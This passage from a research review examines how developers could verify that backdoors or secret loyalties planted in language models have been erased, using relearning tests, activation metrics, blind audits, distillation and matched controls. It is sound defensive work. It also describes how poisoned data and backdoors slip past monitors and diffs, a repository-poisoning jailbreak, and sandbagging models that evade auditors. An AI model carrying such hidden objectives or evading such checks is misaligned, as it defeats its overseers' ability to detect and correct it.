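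These concentrations are high. At 3.125%, a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned conversation, but at one in 10,000 the chance is 1%. The developer would then have to scan everything. In the most diluted mix, the monitor gave its top rating to two of roughly 97 ordinary conversations. At that rate, scanning a million conversations, 100 of them poisoned, would produce about 20,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones.

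The poisoned conversations were also easy to spot because they encouraged political violence. A contract review that slightly favours one supplier would look ordinary to most readers. Lamerton and Roger also cite research on transmitting traits through harmless-looking training data, a technique that could defeat this kind of monitoring entirely.

### Removing one backdoor and disabling others

If a second implant leaves no trace in the data, the developer may have to hope that removing the first one disabled it too. Bouger and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on when removing one implant also disables another. They used four pairs of backdoors. One pair switched the output to French or German, another made it positive or negative, a third put it in upper or lower case, and the fourth produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a different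 sequence of three unusual words, such as "Chai Noor Strudel".

Bouger and colleagues planted all eight backdoors in two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models by training the models further on web text. Two Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from their original training, so the researchers added only the other six.

To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and followed by the normal continuation. A control run used text with no triggers. They then measured how often each of the eight triggers still worked on 1,000 new texts.

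In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all the backdoors still worked after the control run. Removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also disabled the French one. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the two language backdoors, even though they had been added at a different stage of training.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model, because they mostly survived the removal of the others. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the other backdoors, though. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may use a broader or more robust mechanism. A hidden backdoor that inserts a set phrase about a supplier might also survive the removal of other backdoors.

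All the triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. Bouger and colleagues tested this by replacing one trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor still weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. The pair they chose already had weak transfer, so this doesn't settle the question.

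### The Cross Activation Shift Distance

Bouger and colleagues devised the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) to study why removing one backdoor sometimes disabled others. It compares the internal changes from one removal with those from another removal known to have worked.

Let $h_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the activation of component $\ell$ (an attention head or feed-forward block) at the last token of prompt $x$ before a removal, and $h_T^{(\ell)}(x)$ its activation afterwards. The shift is the cosine distance between them:

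$$d^{(\ell)}(x) = 1 - \cos\left(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\, h_T^{(\ell)}(x)\right).$$

To study backdoor $b$, they average this over prompts that end with its trigger, which gives one number per component. They do this once for the removal of $b$ itself, giving $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$, and once for the removal of another backdoor $b'$, giving $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$. The CASD is the total difference:

$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_b^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

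Suppose a model has two components, and removing its French backdoor shifts their activations on French-trigger prompts by 0.30 and 0.10. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.28 and 0.12 on the same prompts, the CASD between the two removals is 0.04. If removing the "Bob" backdoor shifts them by 0.02 and 0.03, its CASD from the French removal is 0.35. So removing the German backdoor affected the model's response to the French trigger much as removing the French backdoor did.

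In the experiments, a backdoor usually kept working until CASD fell below some threshold, and then its attack success rate dropped sharply. The overall rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success was around 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the Gaperon models. CASD also fitted the exceptions, since the other removals never came close to the one that disabled "Bob".

The correlations may make the metric look more reliable than it is. They include measurements from many steps of each removal run, and in a successful run the distance and the attack success both fall as training continues. Each backdoor had only seven other removals to compare, so there were far fewer independent tests than data points. The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. In the larger Qwen model, it was 0.90 with cosine distance and 0.73 with Euclidean distance.

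### Could a low distance be positive evidence of removal?

A low CASD is more informative than a search that finds nothing, because it shows that a removal produced changes similar in size and location to those of a successful removal. But an auditor needs the backdoor's trigger and a reference removal of the same backdoor to calculate it, so it can't be calculated for a backdoor that nobody has found. An auditor who has the trigger can instead test directly whether it still works.

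There is also no general passing threshold, since it varied between backdoors and was higher for the two that Gaperon had learned in its original training. Each shift is a distance without a direction, so two removals could push a component's activation by the same amount in opposite directions and still have a CASD of zero.

The reference removal is the biggest weakness in a claim of erasure. Bouger and colleagues judged it successful because the trigger stopped working, but it may only have suppressed the backdoor, in which case another removal that closely resembled it might be equally shallow. They did not retrain any of the models to see whether the backdoors returned early, so nobody knows whether a low CASD predicts low savings.

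They could test this with the models they already have by teaching the French backdoor to a model that had lost it through the German removal, one that had lost it directly, and a matched control. If lower distances went with smaller reductions in the training needed to relearn the backdoor across many such tests, the metric could support a claim of erasure for known backdoors.

### Knowing the objective but not the trigger

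Bouger and colleagues propose a defence in which the developer plants a second backdoor and then removes it, which Huang and colleagues tried on agents. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence for a developer who knows the attacker's objective but not the trigger. The attacker's backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. The developer planted a second backdoor with the same effect and a known trigger, then trained the model to refuse when that trigger appeared.

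In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attacker's triggers worked on 55% to 93% of harmful requests beforehand and on at most 7% afterwards. Training on ordinary refusals alone was much less effective, leaving rates of 24% to 88% in the Llama model.

The method was unreliable when the developer guessed the wrong objective. In one test, the developer's planted backdoor made the model insult the user, which was not the attacker's objective. Removing it lowered the attacker's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but did not lower it in Mistral. The developer's trigger almost never worked after the removal, so a developer who tested only that trigger would have thought the defence had succeeded. Both triggers were inserted strings, so using a similar kind of trigger was not enough to make the removal transfer reliably to the attacker's backdoor.

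Iwahana and colleagues also measured only whether the triggers still worked, so their results support the behaviour claim and leave erasure open.

A developer who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor more directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares a model's average activations with and without the trigger to find a direction associated with the backdoor, then edits the weights so that the edited layers no longer write along that direction. The method needs neither the base model nor the poisoned data. The paper reports that methods that don't need the trigger vary in effectiveness between models and attacks.

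### Loyalties with no fixed trigger or action

A broad loyalty may have no trigger to find. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether anyone can build such a loyalty with current methods. Until somebody does, developers have no positive controls for this case.

The principal gives the auditor something fixed to test, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a "tractable" foothold for defenders. The purchasing developer could give the cleaned model pairs of contract files that differ only in the supplier's name, and compare its cost estimates and recommendations. This test requires the supplier's name but no trigger, and it can miss favouritism in tasks it doesn't include. The developer should run the same pairs through a matched control, because a model with no secret loyalty may also prefer a supplier with a good reputation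 in its training data.

If the developer knows the principal, a relearning test may work better for a loyalty than for a simple backdoor. In Lamerton and Roger's 7B model, a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed sentence worked every time after 896 training examples, while the narrow loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach an activation rate of about 70%. When the control learns this slowly, a model with residue could relearn faster by a much wider margin, provided the retraining examples resemble what the attacker taught.

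## What a positive verification protocol would require

Nobody appears to have published a protocol for verifying that a developer has erased an implanted objective from a language model, but several groups have worked out parts of one. Fu and Gao ran relearning tests on repaired models alongside models that had never had a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues built matched controls for diffs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors a mixture of tampered and harmless models without telling them which were which. The protocol below combines these parts with a few others, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

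### Stating the claim and the future use

The developer should first write down what it wants to establish and what the model is for. If the purchasing model will run only on the developer's own servers and nobody will train it again, the behaviour claim may be enough. If customers will fine-tune it, or the developer will build the next model from it, the developer needs the head-start claim.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds the same choice into a formal definition of backdoor removal. The defender names a set of "canonical" models, which it would trust because they were trained honestly, and a measure of the differences it cares about. Removal succeeds if the cleaned model is close enough to a canonical model by that measure. In the purchasing example, the canonical models are the matched controls. The claim could be that the cleaned model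 has savings of at most 25% on the product-code backdoor and favours the supplier no more often than the controls do in contract reviews, cost estimates and meeting summaries.

Writing down the claim prevents the developer from testing the behaviour claim and then acting as if the test had established the head-start claim. This takes almost no effort, but a model with many future uses will need more tests.

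### Fixing thresholds in advance

The auditors in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues were looking for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. To succeed under rules set before they started, they had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless one at most 50%. A referee also had to score the evidence behind each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

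A relearning test also needs a stopping point chosen in advance, because the result can depend on when the developer stops training. Fu and Gao planted a backdoor in a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that made it output a malicious command when the prompt contained a certain code comment. They edited the weights until the trigger never worked, then trained both the edited model and the untouched base model on five poisoned examples. After one pass over the examples, the trigger worked on every test prompt in the edited model and on none in the base model. After two passes, it worked on every prompt in both. A developer who chose the stopping point after seeing these results could report either that the removal had failed completely or that the edited model had no head start in relearning the backdoor.

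Besides pass and fail, the developer also needs an "inconclusive" verdict for when the tests miss too many positive controls or the matched controls differ too much from one another. With fixed thresholds, some good removals will narrowly fail or come out inconclusive, and the developer can't argue afterwards that they should pass.

### Positive controls

Positive controls show whether the tests would have caught residue. The purchasing developer can train spare copies of the base model, each to favour a different supplier in response to a different product code, and then apply the same removal training as in the real case. Without these controls, the developer would have to rely on miss rates from published work, which mostly measured active implants.

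Some of the controls must be models in which the developer has only suppressed the objective. If the developer identifies these by retraining each copy and keeping those in which the behaviour returns early, the relearning test will catch all of them by definition, so its perfect score will be uninformative. The developer needs copies in which part of the implant is certain to remain because of how they were made. One way, which nobody seems to have tried, is to plant the objective by training only the first half of the layers and then suppress it by training only the second half, which leaves the planted weight changes intact.

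Fu and Gao offer another method, which also shows how small a residue the test can detect. They removed the backdoor's directions from the weights in six rounds. After each round, they measured how much of the trigger's effect on the planted weights remained, then ran the relearning test.

| Trigger's effect remaining | Attack success after one pass | Loss during the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 100% | 0.42 |
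| 37% | 100% | 0.88 |
| 28% | 75% | 1.24 |
| 23% | 42% | 1.56 |
| 17% | 8% | 1.77 |
| 12% | 0% | 1.98 |
| None (untouched base) | 0% | 2.27 |

(Loss measures how badly a model predicts the planted answers, so a low value means that it finds them familiar.)

With 12% of the effect remaining, attack success no longer distinguishes the edited model from the base, but the loss still does. The gap probably isn't due to chance, since the base, a model with the planted weights zeroed, and two with the planted weights scrambled all had losses between 2.26 and 2.37. A developer who recorded only attack success would have passed a model that still retained a small part of the effect.

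Positive controls take a lot of resources to make because each one requires planting and removing an objective separately. If the relearning test catches all 21 suppressed controls, its miss rate is below 13.5% with 95% confidence.

### Matched controls

The untouched base needs no extra training, but using it as the control can hide a cleaned model's head start in relearning the backdoor. Fu and Gao trained one model on 1,000 harmless instructions and no poisoned ones. After two passes over the five poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 42% of prompts in that model, compared with 100% in the base, so harmless training alone had made the backdoor harder to learn. The implanted model had also received harmless instructions. If a cleaned version of it learned the backdoor as fast as the base, the backdoor would seem to have been erased, even though the model was learning it faster than expected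 after harmless training.

The same experiments show how a small test set can mislead. Fu and Gao's strongest method removes the backdoor's directions and fills the space with directions from a harmlessly trained model. On 12 prompts, the trigger worked 25% of the time after two passes, compared with 42% for the harmless model, a difference of only two prompts. With 50 prompts and three training runs, the rates were 43% and 42%. The method made the model about as resistant as one with harmless training, and this slow learning could come from the added directions as well as from the loss of the old ones.

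The developer therefore needs to give the matched controls the useful training as well as the removal training, which it can do only if it has kept the data and settings. In the purchasing example, ten controls would give a rough idea of how much savings vary among models that never had the loyalty.

### Blind auditors

An auditor who knows which model was repaired can explain away any finding as a side effect of the removal. To prevent this, a referee can give the auditors the cleaned model, the positive controls and the matched controls under random labels. Every model has had removal training about some supplier. The auditors know which supplier, but not whether the model ever favoured it, and they estimate the probability of residue in each model.

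Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that this would be a hard test. One team fine-tuned five models from Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbagging, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had two right. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement alone didn't identify a sandbagger.

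Those 240 hours come to 48 per model. At that rate, auditing the cleaned model, 21 positive controls and ten matched controls would take about 1,500 hours. Auditing fewer models would take less time but reveal little about error rates. Taylor and colleagues tested ten models, including those in an easier trial round, and say this was too few for any statistical guarantee. In practice, AI agents would have to do most of the auditing, with people checking a sample.

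### Diffs with different blind spots

The auditors should run at least one diff of weights and one of outputs or activations, because Petrowitsch and colleagues found ways to hide a backdoor from either kind. If the developer has kept the implanted checkpoint, the auditors should also measure how much of the original weight change the removal reversed.

Running more diffs produces more false alarms. If two diffs each raise a false alarm on 10% of erased models, and their errors are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm on 19%. The developer has to decide beforehand whether one alarm is enough to fail the model, and then measure the error rates of the whole set of diffs on the controls.

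Computation is a small burden compared with the other steps. Calculating a Jacobian lens may take more compute than any other part of a weight diff. For each sample text, it requires one forward pass and one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 short passages for one version, and a developer has to calculate the lens only once for each base model. Access is a larger burden, since an outside auditor needs the weights of at least two checkpoints.

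### Relearning tests over several data types and budgets

A single relearning test can miss residue if it uses the wrong data or stops too early. The purchasing developer should therefore retrain on the planted behaviour, on answers in the same format about other suppliers, and on unrelated text, and vary the number of examples, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues did.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also matters. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) retrained each model, including the comparison model, at several learning rates and used the highest recovery at each number of steps. This guards against underestimating recovery because of a poorly chosen rate.

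Suppose the developer uses three kinds of data, each with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. That makes six runs per model, or 192 runs for the cleaned model and 31 controls. The longest retraining runs in the literature on removed knowledge give a rough upper limit on the training required. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens. At that length, all 192 runs would use about 59 billion tokens, or 11% of the 550 billion used to train those models originally. Most runs could be much shorter.

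### Keeping the tests away from the removal team

Even a well-intentioned removal team will keep training until the model passes the tests if it can see them. The audit team should therefore choose its diffs and retraining data privately and tell the removal team only whether the model passed. It should also record every failed attempt.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, gives a further reason for secrecy: the attacker may be an employee. It describes contests in which a red team poisons models and a blue team tries to detect the poison. The blue team first freezes its methods, and the red team then practises against them. If that practice gives the red team a large advantage, AI companies should keep details of their audits from most of their staff.

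Secrecy slows repairs, since the removal team has to guess why an attempt failed. It also weakens over time, because the team learns a little about the tests from each verdict. After several failures, the audit team may need new tests and new positive controls to calibrate them.

### Repeating the checks after later training

A model can pass every test and then regain the behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues observed this with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. It suppressed knowledge related to biological weapons, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect. The same articles produced no gain in models whose training data had been filtered to remove such material. Because the suppressed content was knowledge, an implanted objective may return at a different speed.

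Before release, the purchasing developer can simulate later training by fine-tuning a copy of the cleaned model on typical customer data and testing it again. The matched controls need the same fine-tuning, because new purchasing data could teach any model to prefer a supplier. After release, the developer can run the behavioural checks, which take little compute, on every new version and run the full relearning test only on versions with substantial new training. It must keep the controls and the test data for as long as versions derived from the model exist.

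### Combining the results

Suppose the purchasing developer started with a 40% probability of residue. The diff has the 30% sensitivity and 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$. The relearning test misses 13.5% of suppressed controls and also has a 10% false-alarm rate, so a finding of no savings has a ratio of $0.135/0.9 = 0.15$. These numbers are invented. If both tests come out clean,

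$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 0.78 \times 0.15 \approx 0.078,$$

which is a probability of about 7%. The diff alone would have left 34% and the relearning test alone 9%, so nearly all the reassurance comes from the relearning test.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the tests err independently. Suppose instead that the diff misses every residue that the relearning test misses, while false alarms remain independent. The chance that both miss is then 13.5%, and the combined ratio is $0.135/(0.9 \times 0.9) \approx 0.17$. The probability of residue becomes 10%, only slightly higher than if the tests erred independently, because the diff added little evidence even then.

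A blind spot shared by both tests is a bigger problem. Suppose 400 of 1,000 cleaned models have residue, and 80 of those 400 have a kind that neither test can detect, such as a second backdoor with an unknown trigger. The tests cannot distinguish these 80 from models whose implanted objective was erased.

| Kind of model | Number | Number that pass both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 600 | 486 |
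| Residue like that in the positive controls | 320 | 30 |
| Residue that neither test can detect | 80 | 65 |

Of the 581 models that pass, 95 (16%) have residue. Improving the tests would help only a little, since the share would still be 12% even if they caught all of the 320. The developer can lower it further only by finding a test that works on the other 80.

### Test implants that differ from the attacker's

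The most serious objection to the protocol is that its error rates come from implants the developer made, so they may not hold for other implants. Huang and colleagues found that a backdoor sometimes kept working after they planted another one, but only when the two had different kinds of trigger, so results with one kind may not hold for another. The training method can also affect detection. Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging models were harder to catch if they had learned to imitate a real weaker model's answers than if they had learned from the answers of a model instructed to do badly. The kind of behaviour matters as well, since fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when Bouger and colleagues removed others.

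The developer can have several teams make the positive controls independently and hold out one team's controls while the tests are being prepared. If the tests catch 95% of the implants they were tuned on but 60% of the unfamiliar ones, the 60% figure is the better estimate of how often they would catch an unknown attacker's implant. One of the teams should try to evade the tests. Forethought suggests letting the defenders move last and giving them plenty of computing power, so that they have some structural advantage.

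None of this covers a broad loyalty, for which nobody has a realistic positive control. In that case, the developer can report how the model behaved on the tested tasks but has no measured miss rate to put into the calculation.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A perfect matched control would have the same useful training as the cleaned model but would never have had the implant, so the developer could release the control instead. Verification is worth considering when the developer can build only an approximate control, perhaps because it can't separate the poisoned examples from the useful ones or can repeat only part of the training.

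The simplest replacement is the base checkpoint, which cannot contain residue from an attack that came later. The developer loses the useful training done since that checkpoint but can repeat any part it trusts.

It is hard to know when the attack began. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main route for planting objectives, and it can enter during pretraining on large text collections or during later fine-tuning. They describe a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data and let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. If the purchasing loyalty had entered this way, the base model would contain it too, and reverting to that model would not remove it.

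The developer can test the known trigger on saved checkpoints to find the earliest one in which it works. The attack must have begun by then, but it could have begun earlier, since poisoned examples may have prepared the model before the behaviour appeared. Running the relearning test on older checkpoints would help detect such preparation, though the developer would need a matched control for each one.

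Good records would make verification stronger. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs of who changed what, along with records of the origin of all training data. With these, a developer that finds poisoned documents can see when they entered the data and go back to a checkpoint from before that date. Forethought expects that audits without such records will eventually be too weak to prevent catastrophic attacks reliably. A developer can't create the records after an attack, so it has to keep them for every training run, including the many that nobody tampers with.

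### Retraining without the poisoned data

If no early checkpoint is trustworthy, the developer can train a new model from scratch on filtered data. The best evidence of what filtering achieves comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several models from scratch, with and without documents on biology relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities.

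The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the subject filtered out of their training data, whereas existing methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and combining fine-tuning with such prompts defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried.

O'Brien and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the result applies to objectives. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic or harmful text did not reliably produce models that resisted attacks. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Loyalty to a supplier is a tendency, and any capable model can learn it quickly.

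Erasure requires only that the new model have no head start in learning the loyalty, not that it resist learning it. A model trained without any of the poisoned examples has no head start, however fast it could learn. The harder problem is finding all of those examples. O'Brien and colleagues could deliberately remove too much because their subject has a recognisable vocabulary. The purchasing developer could likewise delete every document that names the supplier and accept a model that knows less about it. But poisoned documents that never mention the supplier would get through, and a few hundred can be enough to plant a backdoor.

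### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues studied distillation as a way to remove an unwanted ability from a model. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a "teacher". They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text and treated Korean as the unwanted ability. For comparison, they trained a model of the same design on English alone.

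Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched those of the English-only model on text in both languages. An auditor comparing the two models' outputs on such text would have found almost no difference. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it far faster than the English-only model learned it. They got the same result when the ability to remove was multiplication and division. These abilities came from the models' original training, not from a planted objective, but the results show that a model can still relearn a removed ability much faster when the output diff is almost clean.

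A student with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Distillation also worked when the teacher was an ordinary unlearned model, which is all a developer would have in practice. The student copied the teacher's behaviour but not the weights that made relearning fast. Distillation worked less well when the teacher had unlearned badly. One method left a teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, but only 62% on the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep. Its student relearned more easily than the other students.

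Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. If $\theta$ is the set of weights after unlearning and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the student starts from random weights. Larger values of $\alpha$ slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. When UNDO was used to remove hazardous knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a weaker setting also slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by almost 5%. Lee and colleagues think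 they repaired that model with too little text.

The distillation experiments did not test planted objectives. Distillation should work well against a backdoor with a rare trigger, because a student that never sees the trigger has no triggered answers to copy. It is poorly suited to removing a broad loyalty, because the student will copy any slant that remains in the teacher's ordinary answers. A backdoor that leaves faint traces on ordinary text, as the first whale backdoor did, may also pass to the student, since the student learns from the teacher's exact probabilities. The developer would still need to run the relearning test on the student.

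With the invented numbers, about 52% of cleaned models would pass both tests. If the relearning runs take 11% as much compute as retraining, and the developer retrains whenever a model fails, the expected compute is about 59% of that needed to retrain immediately. That is close to the lower end of the range for UNDO, and the resulting model has at least a 7% chance of residue. The advantage of verification is larger for models whose original training was much longer, because the relearning runs do not have to grow in proportion. It is smaller if earlier removals have mostly failed.

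### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

All these options rely on records or on tests with measured error rates. However, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some settings a defender can remove a backdoor with a mathematical guarantee, even if the backdoor is undetectable.

Their starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, pick a random number $u$ and calculate

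$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The two uses of $u$ cancel, so the result is $x+y$ if all three calls are correct. Each call has a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if we don't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict a number from a point in space, where the true relationship is close to linear. An attacker may have corrupted the prediction at a particular point $x^*$. The defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, gets the model's predictions there, and extends the line to $x^*$. Each point is random on its own, so the attacker can't have corrupted most of the points the defender might choose. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The basic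 version magnifies ordinary errors in proportion to the number of dimensions.

This procedure protects the answers but leaves the backdoored model in place, so it supports only the behaviour claim. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues can build a new model. They use the suspect model only to learn which terms of the function matter, then estimate the size of each term from trusted data. The attacker's choices have almost no influence on the result, so a developer who used the new model would have no residue to test for.

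Both guarantees depend on knowing the mathematical form of the correct answers. A defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a modest number of trusted examples, but generally has to assume that the correct answers have the required form. Nobody knows of a comparable form for good purchasing advice, or for most of what people ask language models to write. The method must also require fewer resources than training a new model, which a defender with enough trusted data could always do instead.
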